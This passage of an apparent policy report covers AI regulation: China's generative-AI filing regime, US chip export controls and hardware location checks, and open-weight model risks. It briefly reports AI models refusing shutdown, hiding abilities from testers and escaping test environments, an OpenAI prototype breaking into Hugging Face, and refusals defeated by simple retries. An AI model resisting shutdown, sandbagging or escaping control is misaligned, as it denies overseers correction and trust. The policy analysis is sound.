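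A federal floor, which would let states keep more protective laws, may be hard to apply. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) asks who would decide whether a state law is "more protective". That could be hard to judge if a state sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents but defines an incident more narrowly. A floor would also give companies less reason to support the bill, because they would take on federal duties and still have to follow state laws.

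In the November midterms, Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Trump can still veto their bills. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber, so if every member voted, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

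Lieu, who will join the House Democratic leadership in January, wants the Kill Switch Act passed before this Congress ends on 3 January. Any bill not passed by then lapses, and its sponsors must introduce it again. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that lawmakers still had not agreed whether federal rules should override state rules.

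## China: approval before public release

Since 2023 China has barred companies from launching generative AI services that could influence public opinion until they complete a procedure that officials call "filing". Despite the name, it works much like a licence. The main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also polices what people publish online. In May 2026 the White House considered requiring similar clearance before developers released certain models, but dropped the idea.

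### One rule for each kind of product

China has no general AI law. The CAC and other agencies have instead issued a series of rules, each for one kind of product or problem.

| Rule | Draft | In force | Full months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | August 2021 | March 2022 | 6 |
| Synthetic media, such as deepfakes | January 2022 | January 2023 | 11 |
| Generative AI services | April 2023 | August 2023 | 4 |
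| Labels on AI-generated content | September 2024 | September 2025 | 11 |
| AI companions | December 2025 | July 2026 | 6 |

The EU took 51 full months to get from the first proposal for the AI Act to its duties for general-purpose models. The comparison favors China, because an agency order needs no vote in parliament and there is much less to settle in a rule about one product. The EU's amendment to the Act, the Omnibus, took eight months.

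The Chinese rules also build on one another. The first required companies to register recommendation algorithms that could influence public opinion. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026) describes how officials later extended that system to synthetic media and then to large language models. As a result, they did not have to invent a procedure after ChatGPT appeared.

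A short process still leaves time for changes. The draft rule on AI companions covered all human-like AI and required a person to take over the conversation in emergencies, such as when a user seemed suicidal. According to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), the final version covers only services that offer continuous emotional interaction, and requires "necessary intervention measures" instead of a human takeover. It also bans virtual partners for minors. Rules for humanoid robots may come next. HeadTopics' *China Proposes First Mandatory Ethics Rules for Humanoid Robots* reports that three robot makers helped to draft the proposed standards. Involving them brings in expertise quickly, but it also gives them an obvious opportunity to shape the standards in their own interest.

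Narrow rules can overlap or leave gaps. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) report in *Cybersecurity 2026* that a generative AI product needs two filings, one for its algorithm and one for the service. Some Chinese legal scholars therefore want a statute to unify the rules. A group at Nanjing University has proposed a 13-page "basic law" that would leave the details to later regulations. Two articles in state media, however, argued that any systematic AI law would be too rigid for such a fast-changing technology.

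A general AI law has been on the government's legislative plan since 2023. According to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), an official of the state planning agency said on 3 November 2026 that work on the law would speed up. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn* reports that the planned rules would cover a model's whole life cycle and that officials would regularly revise outdated provisions.

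### What a developer must do

Suppose a company in Shanghai has trained a chatbot and wants to offer it to the public.

1. The company checks whether the 2023 rule, the Interim Measures, applies. It covers services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. A tool that only employees use is outside it, and lawyers disagree about some services sold to other businesses, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *外资企业大模型落地中国* (2026).
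2. It works out which procedure to follow. A company that runs its own model, or one it has fine-tuned, must complete a national filing. One that builds an app directly on a model that has already completed filing needs only a simpler local registration, as Sabio (2026), in *What is China’s AIGC Filing?*, explains.
3. It carries out a security assessment based on a national standard. The 2024 version of the standard required at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. Staff had to put at least 1,000 of them to the model and find at least 90% of the answers acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, but no more than 5% of a set it ought to answer, so a developer could not pass by making it refuse everything.
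4. It submits the service filing through the CAC's provincial office and files the algorithm with the national CAC.
5. After launch, it displays the model's name and filing number, labels what the model generates and reports serious incidents.

Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展* describes official guidance on which incidents companies should report. These include serious violations of "core socialist values" and large data leaks. Under the guidance, companies should report such an incident immediately if, for example, it affects more than 10,000 users.

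### How many services, and how long they wait

Companies had completed 64 filings by the end of 2023 and 302 by the end of 2024, according to Cui (2025). By 31 October 2026 the total was 1,245, with another 955 apps registered locally, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The total counts services, not models or firms, as ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) points out.

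The CAC's announcement does not give waiting times or the number of companies rejected. It lists 133 new filings in September and October, about two a day, but each company could still have waited a year. Individual cases give only a rough idea of the wait. Baidu presented its Ernie Bot in March 2023 and opened it to the general public at the end of August, but part of that delay was spent waiting for the rules themselves. Apple got approval for its AI features on iPhones in July 2026, but the regulator did not announce their registration for tablets and laptops until November, according to *Apple Intelligence AI service registers with Chinese regulator* (2026).

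### What approval does not cover

The Interim Measures do not apply to research or internal use. If the OpenAI prototype that broke into Hugging Face had been a Chinese company's research model, the company would not have had to file it. A regulation of April 2026 partly fills this gap by requiring companies and universities to have an ethics committee review AI projects before they begin. Certain high-risk work also needs a further expert review, and a draft list of such work included highly autonomous decision systems. But a company's own committee can do the first review.

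The output tests suit offensive content better than catastrophic misuse. A chatbot can pass while giving unacceptable answers to one test question in ten, a standard far too lax for instructions on making a biological weapon. Even a perfect score would not rule out dangerous failures. A model with a 0.3% chance of failing on each question has about a 5% chance of answering 1,000 questions without a failure, because 0.997^1000 ≈ 0.05. If people then made 100,000 dangerous requests, it would answer about 300 of them. This calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use.

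Some evidence suggests that such weaknesses are real. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* reports that a government-affiliated institute examined fifteen Chinese code-writing models in 2025 and rated two high risk. Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks* reports that in September 2026 the developer Moonshot was reviewing its Kimi models because researchers had got them to explain how to carry out assassinations and make biological weapons. The researchers may not have used the version Moonshot offers in China, so this does not prove the official tests missed the problem.

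The public can see very little of the testing. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021. It found published safety results for 31 of them, only nine of which had results out by launch day, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have tested many more and shown the results only to officials. California's law, by contrast, requires publication but not approval.

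### New attention to loss of control

Chinese officials now talk much more about AI escaping human control. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) from TC260, a national standards committee that works under the CAC's guidance, describes models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities from testers or broke out of test environments into real computer systems. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고* notes that the framework also covers threats to the state's ideology and treats foreign export controls as a safety risk.

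The framework is not binding, but Wen Yuheng, a Chinese legal scholar, said in an interview published by 华侨网 (*新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026) that regulators can use it to assess companies. The Carnegie Endowment suggested that the previous version might preview technical standards and perhaps regulations.

In May 2026 three agencies issued a policy telling developers of AI agents to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. According to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, officials have also begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents. This could set specific, binding requirements on loss of control, but its effect will depend on the tests and on whether it covers agents that companies use internally.

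### Does approval slow a country down?

Prior approval does not always cripple an AI industry, since China requires it and still produces capable models. Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Chinese developer Zhipu, also called Z.ai, said its GLM-5.3 model had beaten Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a cybersecurity benchmark. Chinese AI also attracted about 250 billion yuan of investment in the first half of 2026, 1.8 times as much as in all of 2025, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國生成式人工智能用戶規模突破7億人，普及率超50%* (2026).

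This is strong evidence that a country can require approval without falling far behind, but approval may still have slowed these companies. Nobody knows how fast they would have moved without it, and American chip restrictions make it harder to tell why they still lag.

Zhipu can train a model, test it and have its own engineers use it before filing anything under the Interim Measures. Some Western proposals would require a licence to train a model, which would cause delay at a stage that China's filing system does not cover. China's experience is therefore much better evidence about the burden of approving public services than about the burden of licensing development.

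Approval may even help Chinese developers, because it keeps out foreign competitors. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal advises foreign companies that serving the Chinese public directly with an overseas model is hardly realistic. Apple trained a model for China with Alibaba's support. A country that applied the same approval process to foreign and domestic models, and gave foreign ones a real chance of passing, would not protect its own industry in this way.

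### Does China show that licensing works?

The system has clearly changed what companies do. They file their services, and Mondaq reports that the main Chinese AI platforms introduced labels once the 2025 rule took effect. There is much less evidence that any harm has become rarer, and some of what the system prevents would not count as harm in a free society.

The generative AI rule forbids content that violates "core socialist values", so the assessment that screens for incitement to violence also screens for political dissent. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that key parts of the Chinese state's idea of AI safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". A democracy could leave out the political tests, but that would be a different system, and China's filing record would be weaker evidence of how well it would work.

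Officials also have wide discretion. A service must go through the procedure if it has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability", and a developer cannot easily tell where that category ends. The vagueness lets the CAC deal with a new product without writing a new rule, but it also gives companies a reason to censor more than the law requires. Officials can pressure companies informally too. In June 2025 Shanghai's regulator summoned the company behind the companion app Zhumengdao because its virtual characters had produced vulgar content.

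A new export rule shows how quickly officials can use such powers. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed restrictions on 23 AI technologies, including the core technology of some models with at least 2 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. Companies had a month to comment on the draft but had to start registering exports immediately. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that the ministry can require registration for more kinds of transaction. This is useful if a dangerous technology is about to leave the country, but it also means that a company's business plan can suddenly require official permission.

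### Licensing frontier models in a democracy

Western proposals for licences mostly address catastrophic risk. Anderljung and colleagues would reserve licences for the riskiest activities. In September 2023 two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, proposed an independent body to license developers of the most sophisticated general-purpose models. Such a body would have far fewer cases than the CAC, which has processed more than a thousand services. Kumar and Manning expect about 81 models above 10^26 operations by the end of 2028. But each decision would be harder, because the body would have to judge whether a model could help make a weapon or escape control, and the tests for that are unreliable.

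A democratic licensing body would also face constraints that the CAC largely avoids. A company that was refused a licence could sue, so officials would need published criteria and reasons that a court could review. In the United States, basing a licence on the political content of a model's output would almost certainly violate the First Amendment. It would be easier to defend a licence based on how well a developer contains its models, though companies might still argue that publishing a model is speech.

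In China, companies that build on a model that has already completed filing go through a lighter procedure, which puts most of the burden on the model's supplier. This approach could work elsewhere. A frontier licence designed this way would partly answer the objection that licensing crushes small firms, although a start-up training its own frontier model would still need the full licence.

The objection about political power is harder to answer. A government that can refuse a licence can threaten to do so unless a developer changes its model's answers or hands over users' data. Courts and precise criteria limit that danger, but both take time, and the criteria go out of date. A legislature could get closer to China's speed by leaving more to officials' judgement, but that would make such threats easier.

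## US export controls on AI chips

The United States has tried to limit which AI models Chinese companies can build by restricting the chips they use. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, issued its first rules on AI chips in October 2022. It has revised them repeatedly since, usually because companies had found a way around the previous version.

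### A short supply chain

Chips are easier to control than model weights, which a developer can send abroad in hours, or training methods, which engineers take with them when they change jobs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons. Outsiders can detect large training runs because the buildings they need use a great deal of electricity. Sellers can refuse to supply a buyer, and officials can measure how many operations a chip can perform.

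Very few firms can make advanced AI chips. Nvidia and a handful of rivals design them. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures the processors on silicon wafers, using machines from the Dutch company ASML that print fine patterns with ultraviolet light. Memory makers, mostly South Korean, supply high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it in use. TSMC then joins the processor and memory in one package. Epoch AI treats wafers, packaging and memory as the three critical components.

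Most AI chip manufacturing happens outside the United States, but US law can still apply to it. Under the "foreign direct product rule", goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment may require a licence. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* notes that the rule can cover a product that has no American parts and never enters the United States.

### How each rule led to the next

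The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the first controls, which covered powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them, on 7 October 2022. The official aims were to hinder China's development of advanced weapons and its human rights abuses, according to Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries* (2022).

The 2022 rule restricted chips that were both powerful and quick to exchange data with one another. Nvidia responded with the H800, which was as powerful as its leading chip, the H100, but exchanged data more slowly. In October 2023, BIS dropped the data-exchange test, which brought the H800 under the controls. Nvidia then designed the weaker H20 to fit the new limit. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* cites estimates that Nvidia still legally delivered about a million chips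 to China in 2024.

Chinese companies could also make their own processors, but they needed foreign memory and chipmaking equipment. In December 2024 BIS restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory and additional chipmaking equipment.

By then the more obvious gap was that Chinese companies were renting chips in other countries or running data centres there. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the analyst Dylan Patel said that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and that much of it served ByteDance and other Chinese firms. The Biden administration responded in January 2025 with the AI diffusion rule, which required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with easy terms for 18 favoured countries and limits on how many chips most others could receive. It also controlled exports of the weights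 of some advanced closed models.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the diffusion rule, shortly before companies had to comply, and offered no replacement. Quartz (2026) reports that this raised doubts about whether Chinese firms' overseas subsidiaries could buy Nvidia's newest chips without a licence. BIS said on 31 May 2026 that they could not, and that a 2023 rule had already prohibited such purchases (Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*).

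Policy on direct sales to China changed direction several times, for reasons that had little to do with loopholes. The administration required a licence for the H20 in April 2025 and relented in July. Chinese regulators then told companies not to buy it. On 8 December President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could have the H200, which matches the processing power of the H100, a chip the 2022 rule had barred from China. According to *News and Updates* from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the exporter must show that the sale will not reduce supply to American customers and that the buyer screens its own customers, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips. BIS said such sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem".

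### The rule on overseas data centres

A new rule of 19 November 2026 directly restricts renting advanced chips to companies based in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo. Exporters need a licence to send such chips to any foreign data centre that they know will give these companies more than a set amount of computing power. The rule also applies to chips already abroad if their owner starts renting them to these companies. According to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), some operators that already serve Chinese customers must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue.

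The limit is low enough that 758 H100s would exceed it, or 223 of the newer B300s, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates. Running at a third of full speed with 16-bit arithmetic, 758 H100s would take about 15 months to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. BIS counts data centres together if they share work over a network, so a company cannot avoid the limit by splitting its work among them. A supplier must also identify the data centre's customers and their owners. If the data centre refuses to say, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a violation.

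The rule also requires a licence for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of smuggling. Companies with American owners are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports.

National Law Review notes that the rule's text does not cover data centres inside the United States, because the chips in them have not been exported. Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* reports industry insiders as saying that Chinese firms were already looking for capacity in the United States and Europe through local companies with no obvious link to China. This might be legal in the United States, though it would be evasion in Europe.

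The rule may also be open to challenge in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to treat renting out computing power as a service outside its rules in its advice. BIS had also supported a bill to give it power over remote access, but Congress did not pass the bill. A data-centre owner could cite both facts to argue that BIS lacks the authority it now claims.

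### How much computing power China has

Analysts convert different chips into "H100-equivalents", the number of H100s that would provide the same computing power. The figures below are all for the end of 2025 and come from two 2026 Epoch AI publications, *Diversion and resale* and *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*. The figure for legal Chinese supply is derived from a ratio Epoch AI gives.

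| | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| All AI chips sold worldwide | about 20 million |
| OpenAI's use | about 1.7 million |
| China: bought legally or made at home | about 1.2 million |
| China: smuggled | 660,000 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) |

By these figures, there are only slightly more AI chips in all of China than one American company uses. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a higher total of about 2.7 million, partly because it includes rented Western capacity.

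The smuggling estimate is the least certain number in the table. Epoch AI added up the chips that indictments and news reports described as diverted or missing, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and scaled the total up to account for undiscovered cases. As a second method, it multiplied the number of grey-market sellers in China by the amount each probably sold. The two results overlap, but the range is wide because the authorities and journalists may have found anywhere from a tenth to most of the trade. Customs records also suggest that smuggling is large. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

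Enforcement has become more active but remains slow. According to a joint statement from the Commerce and Justice Departments, reported in Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*, 17 people faced charges in six smuggling investigations. The same statement concerned a Singaporean company that officials began investigating in 2024. More than two years later, they had announced no charges against it.

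Fines alone may not deter smugglers. In February 2026 BIS fined Applied Materials, a maker of chipmaking equipment, twice the value of its illegal shipments, which BIS said was the legal maximum. Epoch AI suggests that smuggled servers may sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so a smuggler might make $50,000 to $100,000 on a $100,000 server. If the authorities caught a quarter of shipments, close to Epoch AI's central guess, and always imposed the maximum fine of $200,000, fines would average $50,000 per smuggled server. Deterrence would then depend mainly on the threat of prison.

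### What the controls have caused

Chinese developers say they are short of computing power. Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba said this was part of the reason research had repeatedly slowed over the past year, Hindustan Times reports. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers after releasing its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. A person familiar with its operations told Reuters that major releases, which usually come six months apart, could take a year or more if Moonshot lost all its overseas computing capacity (The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026)).

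Export controls are only partly responsible for this. American developers are short of chips too, and Epoch AI reports that the price of renting them rose by about 30% in early 2026. Chinese firms also have less money to spend. The six leading ones earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so they would probably have bought fewer chips than their American rivals even without the controls. Beijing caused part of the shortage by discouraging purchases of the H20. The Business Times reports that Zhipu's next flagship model was late partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation.

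Still, the smuggling would be hard to explain if the controls had no effect. Buyers pay well above the list price for chips without a warranty, and Chinese companies rent computing power abroad that they could have built at home without the controls. Chinese buyers spent almost $18 billion on H20s between the chip's introduction in 2024 and the licence requirement of April 2025, so they had money for more chips when they could get them.

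The controls have probably done even more to hold back Chinese chipmaking. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese maker, to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's best chip has about half the performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. The main limit on Huawei's production is the supply of high-bandwidth memory. Chinese chipmakers were behind before 2022 and might have stayed behind without the controls, but the controls restrict the memory and equipment that Huawei lacks.

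The controls have affected Chinese models less than one might expect from these figures. At the end of 2025, the best Chinese models scored about the same on Epoch AI's capability index as OpenAI's best model as of April, a lag of roughly eight months, with wide margins of error. The lag would have been shorter without the controls, but nobody knows by how much.

A rough calculation gives an idea. Suppose the leading developers use four times as much compute in training each year and get six times as much out of each operation, as earlier estimates suggest. Their effective compute then grows 24-fold a year. If the controls left a Chinese developer with a third of the compute it would otherwise have had, they set it back by

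ln 3 ÷ ln 24 ≈ 0.35 years,

or about four months. Even a tenfold shortage would cost about nine months. The third is only an assumption, and the lag would increase each year if Chinese compute kept growing more slowly than American compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* found that China's share of the world total had been falling, though it did not count smuggled chips. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that he expects the gap between models to widen in the near term.

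These estimates concern commercial models. The original purpose was to slow China's military, and they say little about whether that has happened.

### Lost sales, faster rivals and strained allies

Export controls cost American chipmakers revenue that could pay for research, and most of the $18 billion that China spent on H20s went to one company. The loss is smaller when other customers would buy the same chips, as they would in a shortage.

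Nvidia's founder, Jensen Huang, has argued that it is better for China to depend on American technology than to develop its own. Export controls give Chinese developers a reason to use Huawei's chips and guarantee Huawei a market. DeepSeek is training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei's chips, according to Hindustan Times. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours controls, replies that Huawei cannot meet even Chinese demand, so American sales would add to China's total instead of replacing Huawei's. It also expects Beijing to protect its chipmakers whatever Washington does, and China's ban on buying Nvidia's H20 chips supports that view. The think tank's argument looks stronger over a few years, but Huang could turn out to be right over ten or fifteen, in which case the United States would have lost both the sales and its control over China's supply of chips.

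Efficient training also weakens the controls by making it easier to train a model on smuggled chips. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations. About 35,000 H100s running at a third of full speed could do that many in 100 days. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had already brought almost twenty times as many chips into China. But those chips are spread among many buyers, and a training run needs thousands in one place. Developers also need chips for experiments before a large run and for serving customers afterwards. Chinese industry insiders told Hindustan Times that clusters of smuggled chips fall far short of demand.

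The controls harm some companies in friendly countries. The 2024 memory rules restricted what South Korean firms could sell. Under the November 2026 rule, a Malaysian data-centre company needs a licence for chips that an American competitor in the same city can import without one. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns that chip designers in Israel face immediate disruption because they cannot qualify for one of the rule's exemptions. If enough allies see American technology as unreliable, they will have a reason to build supply chains without it, and US law will then apply to less of the industry.

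China can also retaliate. It dominates the supply of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, and in October 2025 it announced broad limits on exporting them. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025), China suspended those limits the next month, and in return the United States suspended for a year a rule that extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted companies. If a government trades away a security control in a commercial negotiation, companies and allies may doubt that security was the reason for the control.

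### Checks built into the hardware

Export controls depend on knowing where a chip is and who uses it after the sale. Ansari points out that the controls provide no way to find this out. Officials rely on paperwork, tips and occasional visits. Several proposals would use the chip itself to provide this information.

The simplest is a location check. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored inside it, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets its answer in 4 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 800 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 400 kilometres and cannot be in China. A slow network can make a chip look farther away than it is, but it can look nearer only if someone has extracted the key and put it in another device.

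Remote location checks are feasible with current technology if a chip already has the required cryptographic key, and they would make it much harder to hide thousands of missing chips. Officials would need a register of which chips should respond, and would still have to investigate those that did not. The checks would not address chip rental, because a chip in Malaysia would pass no matter who was using it.

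Other tools look at how customers use chips. Ansari rates 20 of them by how close they are to working.

| Check | How it works | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Billing records | The data centre reports how many chips a customer used and for how long | Usable now |
| Workload classification | Software infers from power and network use whether a customer is training AI | Usable now with honest customers |
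| Customer identity checks | The data centre verifies who owns and runs the customer | Near-term |
| Metering on the chip | The chip counts its own operations and could stop at a limit | Needs research |

Workload classifiers have reached 95% accuracy, but researchers have not systematically tested them against customers who disguise their work. A customer that one data centre turns away can also spread its work among several others.

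Metering would be much more powerful. One design puts 10,000 small security circuits on each chip, which would take up less than 1% of an H100. The H100 already counts its operations, but only to help find faults, and an owner could tamper with the counters. Ansari cites an estimate that a secure version would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Few governments want hardware that the US government might be able to switch off, so any such mechanism also gives foreign buyers a reason to prefer Chinese chips.

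### No safety duty for those who get the chips

Export controls limit who can have large amounts of computing power, but they don't regulate how buyers develop AI. An American developer can buy 100,000 chips without telling BIS what it will train or how it will keep the model from escaping. The laboratory tests required for H200 exports check the chips' performance and security, not the models that Chinese buyers will train. The diffusion rule covered some model weights, but only their export, and BIS removed that control in November 2026. None of the chip rules would have applied to the OpenAI test that led to the Hugging Face intrusion.

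Controls could make domestic safety rules easier to adopt. In the earlier example of two racing firms, a fine on the home firm let its careless foreign rival win. If export controls put that rival four months further behind, a government could require a month of testing before release and its own firms would still be ahead. But if American developers use the extra time to speed up development, the controls will have changed who leads the race without making any developer more careful.

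## Open-weight models: rules for models that anyone can copy

Export controls make it harder to train an advanced model, but they have little effect on one whose weights are already public. People can download it anywhere, including in countries barred from buying the chips its developer used. In 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese, and they trailed the best closed models by a few months.

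### What changes when the weights are public

A developer that publishes its model's weights permanently loses the power to monitor users, ban them, repair safeguards or withdraw the model, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). The developer can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who has the weights can often undo that training, and sometimes they don't need to. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by trying a few more times.

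Users can also publish their altered versions. A developer that finds a flaw can offer a corrected model but cannot make anyone switch to it.

### How far open models trail

The Chinese developer Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July 2026 and published its weights later that month. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open model at the time, according to thezvi's *On Kimi K3*. France's Mistral published the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October, The Next Web reported, and Amazon released Ergo on 1 December.

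The latest estimate of the lag comes from the engineer Sebastian Raschka, whose method is described by HeadTopics. For each open model, Raschka found the first closed model to reach the same score on a fixed index and counted the days between the two releases. Most of the main open models were two to six months behind when they came out. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind, its successor K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind, and Ergo was 175 days behind. The lag then grows until a better open model appears. On 3 December, K3.1 Pro was still the best open model, and 93 days had passed since a closed model first reached its score.

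Other estimates of the lag in general ability are similar. Epoch AI found that it averaged four months between January and May 2026. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, put it at 4.4 months, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* in Tom's Hardware.

The lag is longer for cyberattacks. AISI measured four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten in 2025, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months as of October. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes tests of K3 that British and American officials ran in July. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the leading American models took full control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks based on real flaws in Chrome, while K3 never did. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed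 17 of 32 steps on average and finished once in ten attempts. A general index can therefore make an open model look closer to the frontier than it is on the tasks that worry governments most.

Hardware also limits who can run these models. K3 takes up about 1.5 terabytes, and Mozilla's configuration for serving it lists at least 64 specialised chips. On the index Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top score, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 below. But this limit weakens with time. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models for a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less.

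### Falling prices

AI capabilities also spread when developers keep their weights secret, because using them gets cheaper. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question, a drop of about 725-fold.

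The price of a newly reached level of performance falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first, but this slows to 4.7-fold a year after two years. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates the overall decline at 5- to 10-fold a year. Prices can also fall because companies sell at a loss, and a benchmark question is much simpler than a real attack. Still, if a harmful task needed $10,000 worth of AI use today, a 13-fold annual decline would reduce that to about $770 in a year and $59 in two.

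However, Luna is a closed model, so OpenAI can still refuse a customer who wants to use it for a crime. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, Tabarrok (2026) even counts falling prices as a reason to worry less about open models, since closed ones are getting cheaper too. The 13-fold figure measures how quickly people can afford an ability, not how quickly they can get it without supervision. Unsupervised access depends on published weights, cheap training or theft.

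### Distillation and the attempts to stop it

Distillation is hard to detect because a competitor's requests to the stronger model can look like ordinary use by a busy customer.

In late July, within a week of K3's publication, the White House stepped up its accusations that Chinese companies were improperly distilling American models. It hinted at sanctions and at a ban on American companies using Chinese models, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*. Some officials also wanted to put the developers on trade blacklists, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*. Nvidia's Jensen Huang published a letter opposing restrictions on open models, and 235 companies had signed it by the end of the week. Google and OpenAI joined a day late.

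The legal basis for stopping distillation is weak. @IT notes that developers accuse distillers of breaking their terms of service, not of infringing copyright, because it is unclear how copyright law applies. An American developer might sue a Chinese laboratory that opened an account, though collecting damages would be hard. The developer has no contract with the thousands of people who later download the laboratory's model, so it cannot hold them to its terms. A ban on using Chinese models would stop law-abiding American firms from using them but would do little to stop criminals.

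Technical barriers may work better, and they were apparently one reason for the delay to Zhipu's next flagship model. But nobody has established how much distillation matters. Semafor's *View* notes that some experts doubt the White House's claim that Moonshot built K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable, while thezvi thinks distillation helped but was far from the whole explanation. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects AI, points to another source of progress. Leading American laboratories pay huge sums for simulated tasks to train their models on, and their followers later buy the same tasks at a steep discount. Blocking distillation would not affect these purchases.

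### Why cheap models might catch up

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that developers with small budgets will eventually come close to the leaders even if the leaders' spending keeps growing exponentially. Their model starts from a scaling law for the loss, or error in predicting text:

loss = 1.7 + 1070 × *C*^−0.155

Here *C* is training compute, and 1.7 is a floor that no amount of compute can get below. Two developers each start with $1,000. Better chips give both of them 1.4 times as much compute per dollar each year, and better algorithms make each operation 2.8 times as useful. One developer goes on spending $1,000, so its effective compute grows about 3.9-fold a year. The other also multiplies its spending by 3.57 each year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold. The formula then gives these results:

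| Years | Leader's spending | Loss on $1,000 | Leader's loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 2.55 | 2.55 | 0 |
| 3 | $45,000 | 2.15 | 1.95 | 0.20 |
| 6 | $2.1 million | 1.94 | 1.77 | 0.17 |
| 10 | $336 million | 1.80 | 1.71 | 0.09 |

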